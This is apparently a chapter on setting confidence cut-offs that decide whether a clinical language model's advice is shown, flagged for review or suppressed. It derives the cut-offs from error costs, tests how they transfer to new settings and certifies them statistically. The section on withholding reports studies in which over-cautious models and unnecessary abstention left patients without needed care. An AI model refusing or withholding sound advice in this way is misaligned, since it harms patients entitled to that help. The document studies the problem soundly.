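Disputed answers matter most at the top of the scale, where errors are few. Suppose 10 of the 20 recommendations marked wrong in the invented top band were acceptable alternatives that the panel did not prefer. Counting them as correct would raise accuracy from 95% to 97.5% and shrink the gap from the score of 0.98 from 3 points to half a point, so most of the apparent overconfidence would have come from the marking.

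The definition of "correct" can matter more than mistakes in applying it. In the study of Cedars-Sinai Connect, reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and potentially harmful in 2.8%. Accuracy is therefore 77.1% if "correct" means optimal, but 97.2% if it means not potentially harmful. A score calibrated to one definition would be badly miscalibrated for the other. The second definition better suits a gate meant to catch dangerous advice.

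The clinicians responsible for the service should decide what counts as a correct recommendation and write it down before the review starts. For antibiotics, they might count a recommendation as correct if local guidelines allow it for that patient. The patient's recovery is a poor test of correctness, because many people recover after taking the wrong antibiotic.

At least two specialists should then mark each recommendation independently, with a third to settle disagreements. A majority vote is simple, but it treats a two-to-one split as unanimous. The hospital could instead use the share of reviewers who accept the recommendation, 0.67 if two of three accept it, as the outcome in the Brier score. It should keep this share separate from partial credit, because a prescription that all three reviewers consider slightly too long is a different problem from one that a single reviewer considers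 dangerous, even if both score 0.67.

Where the specialists remain divided, the hospital can calculate the results twice, counting the disputed recommendations first as right and then as wrong. In the hypothetical top band, with 10 recommendations in dispute, the error rates would be 2.5% and 5%, respectively. If the hospital's limit for unflagged advice is 4%, the gate may show the band's recommendations only if the disputed ones are counted as right.

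## Setting the two cut-offs from the costs of error

A hospital that limits errors in unflagged advice to 4%, or to 10%, needs a reason for choosing that limit, usually the harm that errors do. If the hospital is willing to estimate that harm in rough numbers, it can calculate both cut-offs from them.

### From costs to cut-offs

The calculation uses five quantities:

- p, the calibrated chance that a recommendation is right;
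- C, the harm of acting on a wrong one;
- r, the cost of reviewing a flagged one, which is mostly a clinician's time;
- m, the share of flagged errors that the reviewer misses;
- B, the benefit lost when the gate withholds a right one.

C, r and B must be in the same unit, but any unit will do, because only their ratios affect the result. The table uses invented values of C = 100, r = 5, m = 0.4 and B = 40.

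| Outcome | Cost if the advice is right | Cost if it is wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show | 0 | C = 100 | (1 − p)C |
| Flag | r = 5 | r + mC = 45 | r + m(1 − p)C |
| Suppress | B = 40 | 0 | pB |

The gate should show, flag or suppress each recommendation, whichever has the lowest expected cost. For a recommendation with a 95% chance of being right, the expected cost is 5 for showing, 7 for flagging and 38 for suppressing, so showing is best. At 75%, the costs are 25, 15 and 30 respectively, so flagging is best. At 30%, they are 70, 33 and 12, so suppressing is best.

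Each cut-off is the value of p at which two neighbouring outcomes cost the same. For showing and flagging,

(1 − p)C = r + m(1 − p)C

which rearranges to (1 − p)C(1 − m) = r. The left side is the harm that a review prevents on average, so a flag is worthwhile when that harm exceeds the cost of the review. Solving for p gives

show cut-off = 1 − r / [C(1 − m)].

For flagging and suppressing, r + m(1 − p)C = pB, and collecting the terms in p gives

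suppress cut-off = (r + mC) / (B + mC).

With the invented costs, the show cut-off is 1 − 5/60, or 0.917, and the suppress cut-off is 45/80, or 0.563.

These cut-offs apply to calibrated probabilities, so in the worked example the gate should compare each band's observed accuracy with the cut-offs. It then shows the top band, flags the next two and suppresses the bottom two.

| | Original cut-offs (0.85 and 0.50) | Cost | New cut-offs (0.917 and 0.563) | Cost |
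|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 600, of which 50 wrong | 5,000 | 400, of which 20 wrong | 2,000 |
| Flagged | 320, of which 104 wrong | 5,760 | 400, of which 80 wrong | 5,200 |
| Suppressed | 80, of which 24 right | 960 | 200, of which 90 right | 3,600 |
| Total | | 11,720 | | 10,800 |

Flagging the 0.85 to 0.95 band accounts for 800 of the 920 saved. Suppressing the 0.50 to 0.70 band saves only 120, because its accuracy of 55% is just below the cut-off. If B were 42 instead of 40, flagging that band would cost slightly less than suppressing it. No hospital can know B that precisely, but it doesn't need to, because near a cut-off the two outcomes it separates cost nearly the same.

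Without a gate, the 210 errors would cost 21,000. Flagging all 1,000 recommendations would cost 13,400, so in this example most of the benefit comes from having someone review the advice at all. This comparison assumes reviewers would be as careful with 1,000 flags as with 400.

### Different cut-offs for different advice

The next table changes only the harm of acting on wrong advice.

| C | Show cut-off | Suppress cut-off | Shown | Flagged | Suppressed |
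|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0 | 400 | 600 |

A recommendation that is 90% likely to be right should be shown when an error costs 20, flagged when it costs 100 and suppressed when it costs 1,000. No single pair of cut-offs can do all three. If the hospital used the pair set for an error cost of 100 on the most dangerous advice, the total cost would rise from 26,400 to 57,600. Using that pair on the least dangerous advice would raise the total from 3,880 to 6,640, mainly because the gate would withhold useful recommendations.

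The bottom row assumes that the harm from withholding correct advice is 40 however dangerous the drug is. That is often unrealistic, because conditions treated with dangerous drugs are usually dangerous themselves. If B is 400 when C is 1,000, the suppress cut-off falls from 0.92 to 0.51, while the show cut-off stays at 0.99. The gate would then flag 920 of the 1,000 recommendations. High stakes are therefore a good reason to require review, but they justify suppression only if showing a wrong recommendation does much more harm than withholding a correct one.

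Some published systems let the user vary the threshold. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic program in which a language model only interprets the patient's answers and words the questions, while a separate statistical module calculates the probability of each disease. The program commits to a diagnosis when the probability of the most likely disease reaches a threshold, and abstains if none has done so by the last permitted question. Kesmen and colleagues suggest a low threshold for high-volume triage and a high one for safety-critical referral. But a heart attack can also be missed in high-volume triage, so patient volume alone would not justify a low threshold there.

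The depression-screening system in *R-GCRED* weights a missed case twice as heavily as a false alarm, because a missed case may lose the chance of further assessment. If the only options are to recommend assessment or not, that ratio implies recommending it when the probability of depression is above one in three. The stated reason supports a ratio above 1, but it doesn't show why the ratio should be 2 rather than 5. The system also abstained in 8.7% of cases, using separate limits on uncertainty and on missing evidence. Neither limit includes a weight for abstaining, so the calculation can't show whether 8.7% is too high or too low.

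### When review catches too little

If reviewers miss 90% of flagged errors, the show cut-off falls to 0.50 and the suppress cut-off rises to 0.73. The suppress cut-off is then above the show cut-off, so flagging never has the lowest expected cost. A review costs 5 and prevents only a tenth of the expected harm.

The gate then needs a single cut-off between showing and suppressing, where (1 − p)C = pB:

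single cut-off = C / (B + C).

Here the threshold is 100/140, or 0.714. Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule gives the same threshold if the penalty for a wrong answer is C/B points. The gate shows 800 recommendations and suppresses 200, at a total cost of 13,600. Keeping the original three tiers with such poor review would cost 16,920.

The flag tier is worth having only if

r < (1 − m) × BC / (B + C).

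With the other costs unchanged, the flag tier disappears once reviewers miss more than 82.5% of errors. A hospital therefore needs a local estimate of m, the share of errors reviewers miss, before it can justify a flag tier. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) makes a similar point about models that mark written answers. How often a model abstains isn't enough to show that abstention improves safety; evaluators also need to measure whether the abstained cases contain more errors and how much a physician's review helps.

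The values of r and m also depend on who reviews the recommendation. Suppose a pharmacist's check costs 15 instead of 5 but misses only 10% of errors. For recommendations that are 55% likely to be right, the pharmacist's check has an expected cost of 19.5, compared with 22 for suppression and 23 for an ordinary flag. Sending that band to the pharmacist would reduce the total from 10,800 to 10,500, and the clinician would get 66 correct recommendations that the gate would otherwise withhold. For recommendations more than two-thirds likely to be right, the ordinary flag still has a lower expected cost than the pharmacist's check.

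### Character readers, diagnostic tests and three-way decisions

This reasoning is much older than language models. Chow (1957) worked on machines that read printed characters, and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings in order to find the best rule for accepting a reading. If a correct reading costs nothing, the machine should accept its best guess only when the probability of that guess is at least

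1 − (cost of a rejection / cost of an error).

This is the show cut-off with m = 0, which assumes that a person always reads the rejected characters correctly. With r = 5 and C = 100, the cut-off is 0.95. If reviewers miss 40% of errors (m = 0.4), a flag prevents less harm, so the cut-off falls to 0.917.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. A hospital could likewise set separate thresholds for common and rare cases if it can't correct each group's scores.

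Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and order the test between the two, where it is worth its risks.

The gate's two formulas are a special case of theirs. A right recommendation takes the place of a patient with the disease, following the advice takes the place of treatment, and review takes the place of the test. (So p is still the chance that the advice is right, not the chance of disease.) A reviewer who misses 40% of errors is like a test with a false-positive rate of 40%. Real tests also produce false negatives, and a reviewer can likewise reject advice that was right. If reviewers reject a share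 q of right recommendations, the cut-offs become

show cut-off = [C(1 − m) − r] / [C(1 − m) + qB]

suppress cut-off = (r + mC) / [(1 − q)B + mC].

With q = 0.1, the two cut-offs are 0.859 and 0.592 instead of 0.917 and 0.563. The flag tier shrinks at both ends because review is less useful.

Yao, a computer scientist at the University of Regina, developed a general theory of choosing whether to accept, reject or defer. In his method, each action has one cost if a statement is true and another if it is false, as in the first table of this section. A few lines of algebra convert these costs into two thresholds. The University of Regina's *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)* describes the thresholds as tolerances for incorrect acceptance and incorrect rejection. Liu, Yao and Li call estimating the costs a main difficulty in applying the method.

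Healthcare researchers have begun to treat a language model's abstention in the same way. *When silence is safer*, a review of the healthcare literature, includes a decision-theoretic account of abstention and distinguishes withholding an answer because confidence is low from withholding information because it could lead to harm. The five-quantity model covers only the first case, because it assumes that showing correct advice does no harm. Accurate instructions for stitching a deep wound at home could have a p of 0.99 and still be harmful to give to a patient. A hospital therefore needs a rule for such requests that does not depend on confidence.

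### The choice of model

The costs of error also affect which model is best. The scoring rule of RadLE 2.0, a radiology test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University, amounts to a choice of these costs. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a confident error loses as many points as a confident correct answer gains, and "I don't know" scores zero. A confident answer therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

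With B = 40 and C = 100, the break-even point without review is 71.4%. A model that answers confidently and is right 60% of the time would gain points on RadLE but do net harm with these values. Even under RadLE's milder scoring, the most accurate of the 16 models, Gemini 3 Pro, did not have the highest score. Claude Fable 5 led the main measure with 758 of 2,000 points, compared with 988.7 for human radiologists.

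A summary measure such as AUROC can hide differences of this kind, because it averages over every possible cut-off, while a hospital uses only one or two. Mass General Research Institute's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* describes SA-ROC, a method that marks a "Gray Zone" of cases for human review. Its developers applied it to two FDA-cleared cancer-screening algorithms. Under the strictest safety requirement, the algorithm with the better performance metrics was less safe. A hospital choosing between two models should therefore compare their total costs at the cut-offs it would use.

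### Who sets the costs

The people who choose C, r and B usually don't bear all three. Hospitals pay for review time, while patients suffer most of the harm from wrong or missing advice. A manager who is short of staff has an incentive to set r high, which lowers the show cut-off and lets more errors through without a flag.

Patients taking a blood thinner also differ in whether they fear a stroke or a bleed more, sometimes strongly. *The threshold model revisited* criticises the original clinical threshold model for leaving out the decision-maker's values and preferences. *Two dimension threshold model for medical decision making* adds the patient's valuation of their health to the probability of disease. A gate with one pair of cut-offs for all blood-thinner advice applies an average set of values to everyone. The clinician can correct for that by talking with the patient, provided the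 gate has not withheld the recommendation.

Some hospitals may prefer to avoid numbers. *Risk stratified governance for clinical LLM use* describes a clinician-led framework that sorts uses of language models by potential harm, without formal probabilities. This is a sensible way to decide which kinds of advice need their own cut-offs. But any cut-offs a hospital sets still imply a judgment about how bad one kind of error is compared with another, even if nobody wrote it down.

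A team can work backward from existing cut-offs, such as the original ones in the worked example, to the costs of error they imply. If reviewers miss 40% of errors, a show cut-off of 0.85 makes sense only if acting on one wrong recommendation is as bad as doing about 11 reviews. The suppress cut-off of 0.50 then implies that losing one correct recommendation is as bad as doing about 6.4 reviews. Clinicians may find it easier to judge these comparisons than to choose a cut-off. If they would be willing to do 20 reviews to prevent one wrong antibiotic, 0.85 is too low.

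### Putting harms on one scale

The model requires a single value for C, but wrong recommendations vary widely in cost. If nine errors in ten cost 10 and the tenth costs 910, the average is 100. Cut-offs based on that average are too strict for the nine errors and far too lenient for the tenth. If the hospital can tell in advance from the type of advice which errors would be dangerous, as it might for drugs that patients are allergic to, it can set separate cut-offs. Otherwise it has to use the average.

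C also depends on what the review panel counts as wrong, since the average error does more harm under a narrow definition than under a broad one. A hospital that changes the definition must re-estimate C and recalibrate the score.

The NOHARM project, led by researchers at Stanford and Harvard, shows that specialists can rate harmful actions and harmful omissions together. ZDNet Korea's *AI 의사 못 믿겠네…심각한 오류 4건 중 3건이 '진단 누락'* reports that the team selected 100 real requests for specialist advice and listed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or prescribing an antibiotic. Twenty-nine specialists rated the actions on a nine-point scale from harmful to helpful, and gave similar ratings 95.5% of the time.

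Such ratings would help a hospital rank kinds of advice by danger. They don't give C and B directly, because the formulas depend on ratios and a rating two steps worse need not mean twice the harm. The ratings also don't determine how many minutes of a clinician's time are worth one avoided injury.

An error budget avoids that comparison because the user only has to set a limit on the share of false calls, such as 10%, and doesn't have to put a value on an injury. *Act or Defer*, from a Harvard Medical School laboratory, presents StratCP, a method that selects patients for immediate action while keeping the share of false calls below that limit. It defers the other patients.

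But a budget limits only the average error rate. In the worked example, the original show tier meets a 10% budget, although one-third of its recommendations come from a band with a 15% error rate. The cost calculation with C = 100 flags that band, because showing a recommendation is worthwhile only if its own chance of error is below 8.3%. A hospital could use both methods, setting the cut-offs from the costs and then checking the overall error rate against the budget.

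### What withholding does to the clinician

The model assigns no harm to suppressing wrong advice, which assumes that the clinician then decides exactly as well as if the software did not exist. It also treats B as fixed, although B depends on how often the clinician would have made the same decision alone. If the right antibiotic is worth 100 to the patient and the clinician would have chosen it anyway 60% of the time, B is 40. For a junior doctor who would have chosen it 30% of the time, B is 70 and the suppress cut-off falls from 0.56 to 0.41.

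NOHARM suggests that missing advice can harm patients. ICT&health's *De 12 meest nauwkeurige AI-modellen voor medische vragen* attributes 76.6% of the errors to omissions, such as failing to order a necessary test, and ZDNet Korea specifies that this share applies to severe errors. NOHARM also included an imaginary system that always recommended doing nothing. It caused severe harm in one case in 3.5, compared with one in 4.5 for the worst of the 31 AI tools and one in 11.5 for the best.

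That comparison overstates the harm of suppression, because a clinician who gets no advice can still treat the patient. The experiments that varied the models' caution are more relevant to a gate. Safety was highest at a moderate level of restraint. Gemini 2.5 Flash became less safe when told to be more cautious, while GPT-5, which had been very restrained, became safer when told to be less cautious. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that both premature conclusions and unnecessary abstention can compromise patient safety.

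When advice is suppressed, clinicians used to seeing it may also assume that nothing needs doing, or may be out of practice at deciding alone. If each suppression has an extra cost W, whether or not the advice was right, the suppress cut-off becomes (r + mC − W) / (B + mC).

The show tier is also based on the assumption that clinicians act on every wrong recommendation they see without a flag. If they catch 30% of those errors unprompted, the expected cost of showing advice falls to 0.7(1 − p)C, and the benefit of a flag comes only from the additional errors it helps them catch. The table changes one assumption at a time.

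| Assumption | Show cut-off | Suppress cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.917 | 0.563 |
| Reviewers miss 60% of flagged errors | 0.875 | 0.650 |
| Clinicians catch 30% of unflagged errors | 0.833 | 0.563 |
| Each suppression costs an extra 10 | 0.917 | 0.438 |

In the third row, the 0.85 to 0.95 band moves back to the show tier, because flags would now catch only 9 more of its 30 errors. In the last row, the 0.50 to 0.70 band moves from suppressed to flagged. The cost calculation had changed the tiers of these same two bands, so a hospital could reverse both changes with fairly modest revisions to its assumptions about clinicians.

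## Testing whether a fixed threshold holds in a new setting

The cost calculation gives a hospital two cut-offs for one model, one prompt and one group of patients. If any of these changes, the same cut-offs may let through many more errors, with no visible change on the clinician's screen.

### The same gate with harder cases

A change in case mix, the blend of easy and difficult cases a service sees, can change the error rate among answers that pass a fixed threshold, even if the software stays the same. GPT-4o correctly answered 89% of the licensing questions that Bentegeac and colleagues used. A gate passed 79% of its right answers and 13% of its wrong ones, so 2% of the answers that passed were wrong.

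Suppose GPT-4o then moves to a clinic with harder cases, where it is right only 60% of the time, and the two pass rates stay the same. In 1,000 cases it passes 474 right answers and 52 wrong ones, and the error rate is 10%. In general,

error rate among passed answers = (1 − a)w / [ac + (1 − a)w]

where a is the model's accuracy, c is the share of correct answers that pass and w is the share of wrong answers that pass.

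| Accuracy without the gate | Coverage | Error rate among passed answers |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 72% | 2% |
| 80% | 66% | 4% |
| 60% | 53% | 10% |
| 40% | 39% | 20% |

A recommendation that passes the same threshold is less trustworthy in a setting where the model's answers are less often right. Doctors know this effect from diagnostic tests, where a positive result is less trustworthy if the disease is rare, even though the test is the same.

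The 10% is a rough figure because the study's 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong answers that pass is 8.8% to 17%, which gives an error rate between about 7% and 13% at the harder clinic. The score could also be worse at ranking answers there, as it was for two of the smaller models on Chinese questions.

A fixed cut-off holds if recommendations with the same score are equally accurate in both settings. Harder cases then get lower scores, and the gate shows fewer of them. In the worked example, 5% of recommendations in the top band and 15% in the next band are wrong, so the show tier's error rate would stay between 5% and 15% whatever the mix of scores.

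A fixed threshold lets through a higher share of wrong recommendations when the confidence score doesn't reflect what makes the new cases harder. In the earlier example, the gate showed 450 recommendations for common cases, 4% of them wrong, and 150 for rare cases, 21% of them wrong. A referral hospital's gate might instead show 150 for common cases and 450 for rare ones. At the same error rates, 102 of those 600 recommendations would be wrong, or 17%, compared with 8.3% at the first hospital.

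Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, found a similar weakness in a program that accepts or rejects findings extracted from patients' notes. They wanted a compressed model to replace the full one whenever the two would agree, and set a cut-off meant to keep disagreements below 5%. Overall it did. But among the findings that one compressed model, OpenBioLLM-70B, rejected, it disagreed with the full model 17.4% of the time. At a site whose notes led to more rejections, the overall rate would climb towards that figure. Separate cut-offs for accepting and rejecting solved the problem, although for three of the eleven models this meant sending every rejection to the full model. (Agreement with the full model does not make a decision correct.)

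### Changes of site, specialty, prompt and version

When a model moves to another hospital, the case mix changes, the records have different gaps, the laboratory reports different tests, and local guidelines may make a different antibiotic correct. The model's confidence score may not reflect these differences. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), Maximin Lange, a researcher who tests these systems, recalls models giving a patient from an unfamiliar context the same numerical confidence as a textbook case. This is an observation rather than a measurement. Boie and colleagues measured a threefold difference in calibration error between specialties, which is firmer evidence that a threshold set for dermatology may not suit preventive medicine.

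A new prompt can change both the answers and the scores. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy in classifying images of bowel tissue depended on how it was asked. The information the software supplies with the question also matters. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) held the confidence cut-off at 0.95 and counted the high-risk or unsafe wrong answers that passed it. Averaged over 34 models, these made up 7.5% of all answers when the models worked from memory, 1.4% when the prompt included clean evidence, and 7.6% with agentic retrieval, in which the model looks for evidence itself. A hospital that tested its gate with hand-picked evidence and then switched on automatic search could see about five times as many of these errors.

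A new model version usually needs a new cut-off, because the best cut-off differs between models, as the licensing questions showed. Even compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware can matter, though a supplier could reasonably describe the compressed version as the same model. When Lazem and Teahan rounded each model's weights to four bits, their test allowed the compressed version to make more than 90% of the decisions for two of the models and none for another. With a different four-bit method, the lowest figure was 82%.

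A transferred cut-off can also be too strict. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) moved cut-offs between sets of general-knowledge questions. For two models, a cut-off set on one multiple-choice test accepted no answers on another. A gate that rejects every answer is useless, even though it produces no visible errors.

A threshold set in one setting sometimes holds in another. *CARE* (2026) describes a safety check for medical summaries, with cut-offs meant to keep the omission rate below 15%. When the developers moved these cut-offs between datasets, 19 of 20 transfers stayed within the limit, and the other reached 15.5%. The original cut-offs were cautious enough to tolerate most of the change, but that caution created extra review work, and the developers still recommend recalibrating for a new setting. In *When Should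 LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), cut-offs set on one collection of long factual answers also kept the error rate on another broadly in line with the targets. A transferred cut-off may well be safe, particularly if it leaves a wide margin, but it has to be tested on cases from the new setting to confirm this.

### One cut-off on three sets of medical images

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) is the most thorough test of this problem. The team tested nine ways of scoring confidence on five open-weight vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Two scores came from token probabilities, three from further questions to the model, and four from probes trained on questions about everyday photographs. The team applied all nine to three sets of medical questions: SLAKE (2,094 questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans), GMAI-MMBench (21,748 multiple-choice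 questions from many specialties) and PATH-VQA (6,111 questions about pathology images).

They first tested two of the probe scores by accepting every answer that scored at least 0.8, as a hospital without any marked cases might do. At least one answer met this threshold in 28 of the 30 combinations of score, model and question set, and in 12 of those 28, more than 20% of the accepted answers were wrong. The table gives the results for one probe, BICR, with the share of answers accepted in brackets.

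| Model | SLAKE | GMAI-MMBench | PATH-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 4.1% wrong (7.1%) | 21.4% wrong (28.1%) | 34.6% wrong (4.2%) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.5% wrong (15.4%) | 8.6% wrong (2.6%) | 14.9% wrong (5.0%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.4% wrong (6.7%) | 20.9% wrong (6.3%) | 10.5% wrong (0.6%) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 31.8% wrong (8.1%) | 43.6% wrong (8.9%) | 72.3% wrong (1.5%) |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0% wrong (1.4%) | 0% wrong (under 0.1%) | None accepted |

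A hospital that tested InternVL on radiology questions would have found a satisfactory error rate of 4%. With the same score and cut-off, the model's error rate on pathology questions was more than eight times as high. Some of these percentages come from very few answers (the 0.6% for Gemma is about 18 answers), but the overall pattern does not depend on them.

The 0.8 cut-off was also too strict in places. It accepted only 15% of Qwen's radiology answers, although a lower cut-off would have accepted 54% and still kept errors below 20%.

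### Learn-then-Test

The obvious remedy is to mark some local cases and choose the lowest cut-off that keeps their error rate within the limit. This tends to pick a cut-off that was slightly lucky on those cases. Learn-then-Test, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, introduced, allows for that luck. It works with any model and any score:

1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate, the acceptable chance that the test gives a wrong assurance, and a list of candidate cut-offs. Do this before looking at the marked cases.
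2. For each candidate, count the accepted cases, n, and the errors among them, k. Then calculate the p-value, which is the probability of finding k or fewer errors in n cases if the true error rate were exactly at the limit.
3. Certify the candidates whose p-values are low enough, with an allowance for having tested several.
4. Use any certified cut-off, normally the lowest. If there is none, the gate should not show anything without a warning.

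Two common methods make the allowance in step 3. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of a wrong assurance by the number of candidate cut-offs. With a 5% chance and four candidates, each p-value must be 0.0125 or less. Fixed-sequence testing starts at the strictest cut-off and moves to looser ones until one fails. Each p-value needs to be only 0.05 or less, provided the order was fixed in advance.

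The worked example uses an error-rate limit of 10%, a 5% permitted chance of wrongly passing a threshold, and candidate thresholds of 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50. At 0.95, the gate accepts 400 recommendations, of which 20 are errors. If the true error rate were 10%, there would be about 40 errors, and the probability of 20 or fewer (the p-value) would be about 0.0002. This is below 5%, so the threshold passes. At 0.85, the gate accepts 600 recommendations with 50 errors, and the p-value is about 0.10. This is above 5%, so the threshold fails and testing stops before 0.70 and 0.50.

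The observed error rate at 0.85 was 8.3%, below the limit, but a gate with a true error rate of 10% would have an observed rate this low about one time in ten. To certify 0.85 with the same observed rate, the hospital would need about 900 shown recommendations instead of 600, which would take about 1,500 marked cases in all.

The certificate is valid only if the marked cases and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that if someone shuffled them together, nobody could tell from the cases which group each came from. Angelopoulos and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that every case is an independent draw from the same population. A new hospital breaks exchangeability, and so does a winter surge in chest infections. Marking only the cases that clinicians chose to rate can also break it, because those cases may be unusually good or bad.

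Several recommendations for one patient are not independent. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had five models answer 2,094 questions about only 180 images from SLAKE, and applied one cut-off to the pooled answers. When they treated every answer as independent, they certified a cut-off that accepted 26.9% of the answers, but its error rate on new questions, averaged by question, was 20.9%, above the 20% limit. When they treated each question as one independent case, the certified cut-off accepted 6.0% of the answers. When they treated each image as one case, they could not certify any cut-off. By the same logic, a hospital that grades ten recommendations for each of 20 patients has closer to 20 independent cases than 200.

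### What certification allowed

Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared ordinary fitting with Learn-then-Test for four of the scores. For each model, they set a separate cut-off on half the questions and tested it on the other half, with a 20% limit on the error rate. The fitted cut-offs exceeded the limit in 14 of the 36 combinations where fitting produced one. The Learn-then-Test cut-offs exceeded it in 1 of 20, with an error rate of 20.9%.

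Both halves came from the same question set, so fitting alone caused these failures, without any change of site or type of patient. The excesses were fairly small, and the highest error rate was 27.7%, compared with 72.3% for the fixed cut-off of 0.8. Fitting became less reliable with fewer marked questions. Across a range of smaller samples, the error rate exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases with fitted cut-offs and in 1 of 210 with certified ones.

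The safety requirement greatly reduced coverage, the share of answers accepted. Of the 60 combinations of score, model and question set, 40 had no certified cut-off. When all five models shared one pooled cut-off, the best score accepted 11.5% of answers on SLAKE, 7.1% on GMAI-MMBench and none on PATH-VQA. At a limit of 10%, none of the untuned scores had a certified pooled cut-off.

The pooled results are too pessimistic for a hospital that uses one model, because the five models' accuracy ranged from 31% to 72% and the cut-off had to allow for the worst. For the three models that did best on SLAKE, between 47.8% and 54.6% of answers were accepted at the 20% limit, using the most useful of the four scores for each model. At the 10% limit, 26.5% of InternVL's answers and 23.2% of Qwen's were still accepted. LLaVA had no certified cut-off at either limit, and no model had any answers accepted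 at 5%.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe these limits as "illustrative tolerances, not clinical ones", and few clinicians would accept one wrong answer in five without a warning. A language model graded the answers, and no clinician checked its grades, although they matched one author's on 96.5% of a sample of free-text answers. The models tested were general-purpose and moderate in size. A more accurate model would probably receive a larger certificate, as the better ones did here, but a hospital would have to confirm that on its own cases.

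### How many cases a test needs

In the simplest case, the panel finds no errors in 59 accepted recommendations, and the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of finding no errors in n accepted recommendations would be 0.95 to the power n, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. The table shows how many recommendations the hospital needs if the panel finds errors.

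| Errors found | Limit of 10% | Limit of 5% | Limit of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 149 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 236 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 386 |

The hospital has to choose the sample size in advance. If it kept adding cases until it got the result it wanted, the 95% confidence level would no longer hold.

Fifty-nine cases is also a bare minimum. A gate with a true error rate of 2%, well below the 5% limit, would pass a 59-case test that allows no errors only 30% of the time. It would pass about 63% of the time with 153 cases and up to three errors allowed, and about 80% of the time with 234 cases and up to six errors allowed.

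These numbers apply to one cut-off and one group of patients. A hospital that wanted a separate certificate for each of 20 specialties, at 153 cases per specialty, would need 3,060 marked recommendations. If two specialists each spent five minutes on every recommendation, the marking would take 510 hours of their time, and the hospital would have to repeat much of the work after the next model update.

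Kesmen and colleagues used one threshold for all diseases in their diagnostic program because their 50 tuning cases included too few of each disease to set separate ones. This is understandable, but it leaves the threshold's performance for any particular disease unknown. For a small group, it is safer to flag every case until enough have accumulated. Lazem and Teahan took a similar approach when two of their models produced too few rejections to certify, sending all of those rejections to the full model.

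With more marked cases, a hospital can also improve the score itself. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared two approaches, one using all the marked questions to set the cut-off and the other using half of them to retrain the probe on medical images and the rest to set the cut-off. With 1,000 questions from SLAKE, retraining raised the share of answers that a pooled cut-off could accept from 6.8% to 37.6%. With 500 questions and Qwen alone, it reduced the share from 48.7% to 5.1%, because the original probe already worked well and only 250 questions remained to certify the cut-off. A hospital with a few hundred marked cases should therefore usually use them to set the cut-off if its score already ranks answers well.

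### When a higher cut-off does not help

If a gate lets through too many errors in a new setting, raising the cut-off often works. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* tested this on 10,000 hospital stays in MIMIC-IV, using a conventional statistical model that assigned each stay to one of 12 care pathways.

| Cut-off | Coverage | Correct among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 38.7% |
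| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

Accuracy rose at every step, but the last row covers only about 90 stays. Even with only one error among them, the true error rate could be as high as about 5%.

Raising a cut-off removes the cases between the old value and the new one, so accuracy rises only if those cases are less accurate than the ones that remain. The paper's theorem is that accuracy never falls as the cut-off rises if and only if this condition is true for every pair of cut-offs. If it is false for some pair, there is an inversion zone, a range of scores in which the answers are more accurate than those with higher scores.

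Suppose the worked example's gate moves to a hospital where the top band is only 80% correct, while the band from 0.85 to 0.95 is still 85% correct. With a cut-off of 0.85, the gate shows 600 recommendations, of which 490 (81.7%) are correct. Raising the cut-off to 0.95 removes the more accurate band and leaves 400 recommendations that are 80% correct. The hospital would remove 170 correct recommendations from the show tier and raise that tier's error rate from 18.3% to 20%.

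Whether a fixed threshold holds in a new setting depends on why the model is uncertain. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* distinguishes structural uncertainty, which comes from having too little data about a kind of case, from contextual uncertainty, which comes from a circumstance the model does not know about. A rare infection causes structural uncertainty, and a score that falls when examples are scarce will detect it. A change in local antibiotic resistance causes contextual uncertainty. If nitrofurantoin stopped working against the bacteria in one town, a model without that information could still give its highest scores to recommendations of the drug for textbook bladder infections, and a stricter threshold would keep them.

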